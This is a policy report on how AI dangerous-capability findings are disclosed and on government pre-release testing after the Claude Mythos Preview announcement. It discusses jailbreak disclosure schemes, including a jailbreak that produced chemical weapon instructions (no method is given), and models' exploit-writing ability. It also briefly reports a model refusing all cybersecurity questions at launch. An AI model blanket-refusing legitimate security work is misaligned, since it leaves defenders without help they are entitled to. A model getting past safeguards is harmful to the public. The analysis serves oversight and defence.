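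Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a national security playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks. ODNI, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, would collect secret intelligence about attackers, and CAISI, as it was then, would contribute what it learned from companies and independent testers. ODNI would combine the two and send warnings to CISA and other defenders, at whatever level of secrecy each could handle.

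The playbook also covers models that companies use internally and may never sell. CAISI's agreements with developers appeared to cover only models meant for release, so Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate access to internal ones. They would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. For emergencies, they propose a council that could call on outside experts who already hold clearances. But the council would act only once an AI incident had reached a set level of severity, so it would not act on a finding like the one in the water-company case.

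Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the next crisis is likely to be biological. She once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. She argues that cyberattacks are common enough that companies and officials have built channels for discussing them. Biological attacks are rare, what the government knows about would-be attackers is highly classified, and no established channel connects the government with AI companies. A company can therefore discover that its model gives good answers about viruses without knowing whether those answers supply what a real weapons programme is missing.

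She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, starting with biology, through which companies and the government would exchange classified information. Companies would submit capability findings, suspicious requests and evidence that foreign agents were targeting them, but no identifiable user records. The government would share intelligence about who is seeking such weapons and how. The centre would also run classified tests of models and advise on whether research was safe to publish. She bases the proposal on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings analysts from several agencies together under defined legal limits.

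Hersman acknowledges that export-control laws can make it a crime to pass on information that helps to spread weapons, so a company may be safer saying nothing. Similar laws helped to defeat the plan for selective sharing of the bird flu papers. She thinks a formal centre would make it clearer who may receive what, but that Congress might still have to change the law. She also wants the centre running soon, and takes her timetable from a June 2026 presidential memorandum that gave agencies 120 days to plan partnerships with industry. That may be enough time to choose a host and draft rules, but probably not to pass new legislation and assemble a staff with clearances.

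A third proposal deals with outsiders who discover jailbreaks, or ways past the safeguards on a model already in use. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that most developers offer no proper way to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to tell anyone else without permission, and the companies decide for themselves how serious each report is. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no such agreement. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply when he emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request and had produced instructions for a chemical weapon.

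Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year and grade them on a common scale. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem. The finder could then publish an account of the work and collect a reward, and the clearinghouse would publish how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each model's developer took to fix them. Both writers have an interest in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Their case doesn't depend on that, though, because developers can usually fix a jailbreak, like a software flaw, before a deadline. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends such reports to CERT, but it still depends on developers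 choosing to respond.

### A civilian or an intelligence-led coordinator

Developers, like pilots, are more likely to confide in an office that can't punish them. Pistillo and Stix prefer AI safety institutes partly for this reason, and suggest that the European Union's AI Office, which does have enforcement powers, separate the staff who receive reports from those who enforce the rules. But even an institute without such powers can create legal risk. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that if an institute publicly found a catastrophic risk in a model, the model's maker could face enormous liability in court. A company might therefore hesitate to let even friendly scientists examine its model.

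An intelligence-led centre would start with less goodwill. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks over a jailbreak that the company called narrow. Hersman says the episode left little trust between government and industry. She would bar the centre from passing a company's reports to regulators or the police for use against that company, and would let companies help run the centre. That might reassure the companies, but the public and small water utilities would have no good way to check whether a secret body kept its promises.

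Security clearances matter most when the useful evidence is secret. A civilian office without them cannot check whether a known terrorist group is stuck on a step that a model can now explain. But clearing company staff is slow, and Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens. Many of the people who would have to act on a cyber finding, such as engineers at a water company, will never have a clearance. They can use the intelligence agency's fuller information only after someone turns it into plain, unclassified advice.

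A civilian office would probably be faster for cyber findings, because it could call the vendor and the water companies on the day it received the report. Waiting for someone to repeat the test might erase that advantage, especially on CAISSI's present budget. For a biological finding, the office would have to consult the intelligence agencies anyway, and a centre with secure rooms and cleared analysts would save days of arranging access. Rosen and Covino combine the two kinds of office, but their proposal sends a company's report to CAISSI, then ODNI, then CISA. This involves more steps than the 2024 scheme, and each one can cause a delay.

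The strongest objection to giving an intelligence agency control of the clearinghouse is that its missions would conflict. An agency that has its own use for a capability has a reason to delay any warning that would alert its targets. Hersman would keep her centre out of foreign intelligence collection, but ODNI would find that separation harder because it coordinates the agencies that do the collecting. Civilian offices also have conflicts. The Commerce Department, for example, promotes American industry and may be reluctant to announce that a leading American product is dangerous.

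Zelikow and colleagues describe a possible compromise in which a civilian institute deals with AI companies and does classified work alongside the security agencies. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 gave the US AI Safety Institute roughly this role, and Britain had already set up something similar. This compromise suits the evidence better than a purely civilian body or one run entirely by the security agencies. Civilian staff could send cyber findings straight to defenders, while biological or nuclear findings could go first to staff with security clearances. The arrangement would work only if someone had the authority to decide quickly where each finding should go.

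### The water-company finding, day by day

Suppose Congress had adopted the 2024 scheme with CAISSI as coordinator, the tester's model was large enough for mandatory reporting, and developers had 72 hours to report a confirmed finding. *Coordinated Disclosure* mentions this time limit, which comes from a law on cyber incidents. Every date below is an assumption.

On day 0 the tester finishes the twentieth run and tells the developer. By day 4 the developer's staff have repeated the test and confirmed the result. That day they report the previously unknown flaw to the software vendor through the usual vulnerability channel, which starts CERT's 45-day disclosure period. The report on the capability reaches CAISSI on day 7. An analyst labels it a cyber finding and sends it to the CISA-led group on day 8. CAISSI repeats the test by day 18, and on day 21 CISA advises water companies to tighten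 their remote access and prepare for an urgent patch. The vendor releases the patch on day 40.

The finding could stall before it reached the government. The developer might say that six successes in twenty attempts, against a simulated company, did not amount to a dangerous capability. The tester might disagree, but the firm's contract forbids taking the finding elsewhere, and *Coordinated Disclosure* notes that nobody is responsible for settling such disputes. A whistleblowing channel would help only if the law protected contractors as well as employees, and if the tester was prepared to lose a client.

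CAISSI's own test might fail next if the developer had described the result but left out the tester's instructions and tools. CAISSI's staff might then succeed once in twenty tries instead of six times. They would have to ask for the method, and the developer's lawyers might take two weeks to decide whether it was a trade secret. That would push day 18 back to day 32 and the warning to water companies to day 35. The vendor's work on the patch wouldn't be delayed, because the vendor's report went separately.

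Classification could cause a longer delay. Suppose that on day 10 an intelligence official sees the report and classifies it, because a hostile state is known to be working on the same thing. CISA then can't send its draft advice to the water companies until someone prepares an unclassified version. The tester may also be unable to attend meetings about the result if they aren't a US citizen.

Even if everything ran on time, many water companies would be installing the patch well after day 40. The scheme sets no day for telling the public about the capability. The developer might mention it when the model goes on sale, perhaps on day 90, or leave it out. If a reporter called on day 30, the developer and CISA would have to decide on the spot how much to confirm.

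## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced and a model withheld

The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities by accident, twelve days before Anthropic officially announced the model. On 26 March 2026, Fortune told the company that anyone could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog, including a draft post that described the model as posing unprecedented cyber risks. Anthropic closed public access to the files, blamed "human error" and confirmed that early customers were trying the model (Fortune, 2026).

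### What Anthropic told each group

Senior US officials heard about the model's full capabilities before any outside organisation received it, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Citing CNBC's anonymous sources, heise also reports that the heads of Google, OpenAI and xAI were on a government call before the launch. Anthropic's main rivals may therefore have had some warning before the public did. Anthropic also briefed CISA and NIST, an official told Axios for *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained the briefings by saying that "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

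Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security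 groups.

Anthropic was open about how strong the capability was. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage from a break-in, so the result doesn't show that these exploits could take over a user's computer.

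Carlini and colleagues also reported that they elicited the capability with little more than a copy of a program, its source code and a one-paragraph request to look for a flaw. Because the method was so simple, keeping the capability from attackers depended on denying them access to the model.

Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all the flaws. Software maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them by the time of the announcement. The company described some of the patched ones, reported other flaws privately and held the rest until someone could check them.

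### Proving possession of a secret

Readers could not check claims about flaws they weren't allowed to see. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic commitments, which don't reveal a document's contents but let readers check later that they haven't changed.

A commitment uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and a tiny change produces a different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to create two different files with the same string.

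Suppose the tester in the water-company case writes a report on the vendor's flaw on 1 March, sends it to the vendor and publishes only its hash. On 10 April, after the vendor has released a patch, the tester publishes the report. Anyone can then run it through the same function and compare the result with the hash from 1 March. A match shows that the tester had that exact report on that date. If the tester had since changed "can crash the pump controller" to "can take over the pump controller", the hashes would differ. The method fails for documents that are easy to guess, unlike long technical reports, because an attacker could hash thousands of likely sentences and look for a match.

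Carlini and colleagues published 15 such hashes, covering attacks on web browsers, a smartphone lock screen and other targets. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever could fix it. They also acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the file could even be empty, so until the release readers know only that Anthropic has committed to some file.

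In May Anthropic began a public ledger of hashes for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how entries become more detailed over time:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the date of the commitment |
| After the report goes to the maintainer | Also its status, the date of discovery and the severity ratings |
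| After the disclosure period ends | Also the project and type of flaw, with a file to check against the hash |

This is tiered disclosure that outsiders can check later. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared online, which is the only date outsiders can be sure of. Anthropic also keeps the hash of any finding it withdraws, so outsiders can count its mistakes.

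Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, did that count around September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger listed 202 fixed findings and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, but its dashboard reported 421 patched flaws. Where the ledger gave both severity ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers agreed for only 51.3%.

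In April, by contrast, Carlini and colleagues had reported that outside contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers may know better whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, but they may also play down flaws in their own work. By May, Anthropic had lowered its estimate of serious open-source flaws from 6,202 to nearly 3,900 after human reviewers checked a sample. The claim of thousands of serious flaws is probably still correct, but the early totals were too high.

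### What defenders did with the time

Organisations that could patch their own code seem to have gained the most. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Business customers also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which, unlike Mythos Preview, is on general sale.

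Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and repairs there were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reporting so they had more time to write patches. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of 629 patches, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 possible flaws its models had found, and judged 94% of the ones they reviewed to be real. Most of the delay therefore comes from a shortage of people to check and fix flaws, not from false alarms.

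Delay is risky even if nobody steals the list, because an attacker might find the same flaws independently. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others were finding some of the same flaws.

### Rivals, publicity and the response in Washington

Every other developer could learn from the announcement that this level of skill was possible, but probably learned little about how to reach it. Carlini and colleagues said Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which other companies were already pursuing.

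How soon other developers caught up has not been measured cleanly. Anthropic predicted on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that many others would have similar models within six to twelve months. Fortune (2026) reports that before the end of that month OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The request shows that officials were worried, but it doesn't show that the two models were equally good at hacking. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The comparison is rough because each company used its own tasks, but it suggests that OpenAI needed no more than about seven months to catch up.

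Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. A week earlier it had said that no developer, to its knowledge, had safeguards robust enough for such a release. Safeguards had to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards seem to have met only the first requirement. Critics complained that the model refused all questions about cybersecurity and passed them to weaker models.

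The announcement was also excellent publicity, and some people doubted the claim behind it. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it a "fantastic PR move" and rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding the model gave defenders less of a lead than Anthropic suggested. But Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described as their main concern in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Anthropic's evidence is stronger on that point, and UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. Schneier's objection to taking the company's word for the rest still stands, because nobody can tell from a hash how serious a hidden flaw is.

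The NSA got the model before CISA, the agency better placed to warn ordinary defenders. The NSA was using it by 19 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Two days later Axios reported that CISA still had no access. Anthropic had briefed CISA, but without access the agency could not use the model to test the systems it is supposed to protect. CISA got access around June, but without clear instructions from the White House on how to use the model, according to Defense One (2026).

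The wider policy response was a sharp change for an administration that had favoured deregulation. On 2 June an executive order set up voluntary government previews of powerful models. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued the jailbreak order that made Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company couldn't check users' nationalities, so it shut out everyone. The April announcement clearly helped to start this response, but the jailbreak also contributed.

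### Who should choose the first users

Anthropic first cited urgency to justify choosing the recipients itself. It expected similar models to spread and had no safeguards it trusted, so it wanted the makers of widely used software to start repairs first. Its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the company used its own judgement both in withholding it and in choosing who would receive it.

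In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and acknowledged that the original group had underrepresented power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people affected is sensible for software vendors, but it would leave out a small water company whose failure would be a disaster for one town.

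Four Comcast employees argue in a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, that individual companies should not make these choices alone, because no developer knows all the equipment that essential services use and access can give one company an advantage over its competitors. They propose public rules on who is eligible, how to apply, what users must do in return, who gets access next, and what happens if someone misuses the model. Comcast has an obvious interest, since it runs communications networks and was not among the named launch partners. But the June expansion supports the argument that developers' knowledge has gaps, and publishing the rules would not reveal any flaws.

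*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, focuses more on the risk of governments taking over the choice of who gets access. Once officials treat access as a matter of national security, a few people can decide it in secret, and those they exclude may have no way to appeal. The June order cut off allied users overnight. RUSI contrasts the secret threshold in the American preview scheme with the European Union's AI law, which sets out publicly when officials can demand access. It accepts that tiers can be useful but wants common standards for setting them. Such standards would also give a developer stronger grounds to resist pressure from a government that wants special treatment.

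Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that wasting the head start is the greater danger. He cites estimates that China's best models are three to eight months behind America's. He wants to give these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers also get them. He also wants the government to pay for access where companies won't, and to support testing of open-source software and industrial control systems. The risk he accepts is real, because unauthorised users had already gained access to restricted models. Those breaches reportedly helped turn the White House against wider access.

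The patching figures support Ferren's proposal when applied to companies that can repair their own software. They support it less for volunteer projects, where more users searching for flaws would add to a queue that maintainers already can't clear. Money for reviewers and repairs would probably help those projects more. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

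Anthropic has since moved some way towards the Aspen proposal. In October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply to join. It had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work, but in November it was still vetting applicants itself.

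## Government testing before release: classified in the United States, partly published in Britain

Anthropic told US officials about Claude Mythos Preview before it told the public, although no law required it to. The US government soon tried to make such early notice routine, first through testing agreements with more developers and then through an executive order. Britain already had an institute that tested models before release. Testing is voluntary for developers in both countries, and neither government publishes most of its test methods. The American testers stopped publishing results in June 2026, but the British testers still publish theirs and have reported on their own tests that went wrong.

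### The testing agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, let CAISI test models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

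OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had signed in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* therefore counts every major American developer as a participant, though its list of five omits Meta.

The agreements gave the government access but made no promises to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency about the tests. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

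CAISI's own position was also weak. Congress has never passed a law making the centre permanent, so an administration that dislikes its findings can reassign its work without anyone's approval. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but Tom's Hardware reports that the centre's work changed little.

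### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and White House officials. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only an advisory role in this, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. As worded, the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

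The same agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to what the order calls "other trusted partners". These are the first outside users, whom the developer and the government choose together, and they may get a model well before the public does. Many reports instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. An abandoned draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

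The developer of the model that took over the simulated water company could therefore ask the NSA whether six successes in twenty runs was enough. If it was, officials could examine the model for up to 30 days and then help decide whether the software vendor should be among the first users. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help "local utilities" and other small operators get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. On paper, this gives small water companies a route to access that Anthropic's original list of partners did not.

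The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It is narrower than the clearinghouses researchers had proposed since 2024, because it handles the flaws that models find but not information about a model's ability to find them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding to run it.

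The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or permission before a release, so a developer can refuse to take part. That choice may be less free in practice, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Commerce Department issued an export-control order against the company ten days after this order, and officials then worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, suspects that developers comply because resisting would be worse for them (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). No published evidence shows officials threatening a company that declined a review.

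### The decision not to publish

The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which many people outside government expected to read. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said the government would not "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone. The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies and told them that it would stay private. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why. It had also told the companies that it planned a public event to promote the framework.

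Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. They told Axios that it covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Models with openly available weights are exempt. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and they asked for versions as close as possible to the one going on sale.

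The government gave a much stronger reason for secrecy once it was in court. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework rested on, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and claimed every page was exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

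| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026, which the government cites as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

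The government now argued that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with an official's defence in August of keeping unclassified material private. By then the government had also discussed the framework with staff from at least six large companies. It may have shown them an unclassified version, or classified the document afterwards. Neither would explain why no sentence in the seven pages could be released, not even one giving the maximum length of a review, which the published order already states. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

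A Semafor columnist thinks that the framework serves less to certify safety than to give the government a head start on what is coming, and that a country would want to keep private whatever it learned about offensive hacking. That is a good reason to classify findings, and perhaps the government's plans for using them, but not to hide who has to submit a model or what happens when the 30 days run out.

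### Publishing the threshold and classifying the tests

De Mooy would divide the information differently. She accepts that governments may review dual-use technology before its release and that some of the testing should stay secret. But she points out that the government has published export-control thresholds for decades, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Exporters could therefore look up whether a product needed a licence. She wants AI developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the result. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* likewise argues for publishing the definitions and criteria and withholding only details that would help an attacker.

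The comparison is useful but imperfect. The maker of an encryption product knows the length of its key before selling it, but a model's measured skill at hacking depends on who tests it, with which tools and for how long. Publishing a threshold precise enough to be useful, such as success on a third of the tasks in a named test, would require publishing the test. Developers could then train for the test or stop just short of the threshold. Similarly, after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed versions that fell just below the limits.

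De Mooy proposes using a public number only as a first screen. That number would be the amount of computing power used in training, because a developer knows it in advance and several laws and bills already use thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. She concedes that it is a poor measure of danger, since more efficient algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. Officials would therefore combine it with secret tests and published plain-language descriptions of the abilities that worry them. An attacker would learn very little from reading, for example, that the government reviews models able to take over a company's network without human help.

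Under the current arrangement, agencies may still share their assessments with companies and researchers "as appropriate", and a developer that is unsure can ask. But a company has to know enough about the framework to want to ask, and people in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about it. An independent researcher with no model to submit has even less standing. This seems the best supported of the criticisms of the framework, because the government could meet most of it by releasing a page or two.

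De Mooy's other requests, none of which would reveal a test, concern what happens after a model is found to be covered. She wants a fixed maximum period after which the developer may release the model, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

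### Models that stay inside the company

The 30-day review is counted back from a planned release date, which a developer doesn't have if it trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research. In *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this a loophole. It estimates that in early 2026 the models inside leading companies were about two months ahead of those the public knew about. It expects this gap to matter more as companies use these models to speed up AI research.

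The order does let developers consult the government about models "under development", but it doesn't make clear whether that includes access or testing, or at what stage. Officials reportedly asked for versions close to launch, which suggests that they were not looking for early ones. The criticism therefore holds so far. It also isn't partisan, since Rosen and Covino had asked for access to internal models in their own proposal after Mythos. One of the models involved in OpenAI's July attack on the AI company Hugging Face was unreleased, which shows that a model can do damage outside a company before release.

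The institute offers three remedies:

- Officials could read the existing voluntary framework to include any internal model as soon as it equals or beats the company's best on the classified tests.
- The president could require leading companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do, how much computing power they devote to them and how well they protect them.

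Monthly reports look the most practical. A model improves throughout training, so a rule that applied whenever it beat the company's previous best could apply again every few days, and the agencies would need enough staff to keep up. Reports would also do less harm if stolen. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would make those systems a target. A copy of an unreleased model would be worth far more to a thief than a report of its test scores. The drawback is that officials would have to rely on the company's own account of what its model could do.

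The institute partly bases its case on the large number of foreign researchers at American developers, whom it presents as a threat. That claim is harder to assess, but the case for visibility doesn't depend on it, because the government would want to know about a model that can hack into power stations regardless of its developers' nationality.

### Lead time for favoured firms

In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before it was finished. Knowing how a review works lets a company plan its launch around it, which may save a month.

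The evidence of actual favouritism is mixed. Some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The exemption for open models could help or hurt their makers. They face fewer obstacles than the leading companies, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The exemption also means that the review doesn't cover the open models from Chinese companies that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review was unlikely to cover them anyway.

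The choice of trusted partners is a stronger reason for concern. A bank or security firm that gets a new model weeks before its competitors can find flaws in its own systems sooner and build products that they can't. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published the criteria for joining them. The government withholds the names partly because it drew them from developers' confidential customer lists. That may justify withholding a particular customer's name, although Anthropic named its own launch partners in April without obvious harm. But the criteria are the government's own, so customer confidentiality doesn't justify withholding them. Nobody has shown that officials used the list to reward their friends, but outsiders can't rule it out while both the names and the criteria are hidden.

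### CAISI stops publishing

Soon after the June order, White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

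Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to the White House's science adviser. He argued that CAISI's research should be published where possible because companies that build models and tests could learn from it, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt. He was particularly concerned that CAISI was withholding findings about how Chinese models manipulate content. Secrecy is harder to defend for these findings, since a warning about a foreign product reveals nothing about American capabilities.

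CAISI also changed leaders repeatedly. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April, reportedly because of his ties to the company. Chris Fall replaced him and left within months. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out, but the Associated Press reports that he resigned. The centre was renamed CAISSI in the autumn, and NIST's head now also runs it in an acting capacity.

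In November two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or soften findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Supporters of the closer link argue that it could bring more attention and perhaps more money to CAISSI, which has $10 million a year and no permanent head.

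These views are compatible, because an office can gain influence inside government while the public learns less from it. The new reporting line may also affect what companies disclose. Part of CAISSI's appeal as a receiving body was that it could not punish anyone, like NASA when it collects reports from pilots. A developer will be more careful about what it tells CAISSI if it expects the details to reach people who have a say in whether its next model goes on sale. It is still unclear how much the arrangement has changed, because the account comes from two anonymous sources and the White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI.

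### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. The British government founded it in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Transformer contrasts its central place in British oversight of advanced AI with CAISI's treatment in Washington. UK AISI is not a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model. It gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers.

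The British institute does not publish everything. In 2024 it said it would release only a selection of its results and withhold its methods and anything commercially sensitive or relevant to national security. Late that year, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two countries had much the same practice at that time.

Two publications from 2026 give some idea of what the selection includes. The first reported that Mythos Preview could complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The institute ran them on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. The result gave the public an assessment from someone other than Anthropic, at a time when most of the company's own evidence consisted of hashes. Success in a simulation doesn't show that a model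 could successfully attack a well-defended company whose staff were looking for intruders.

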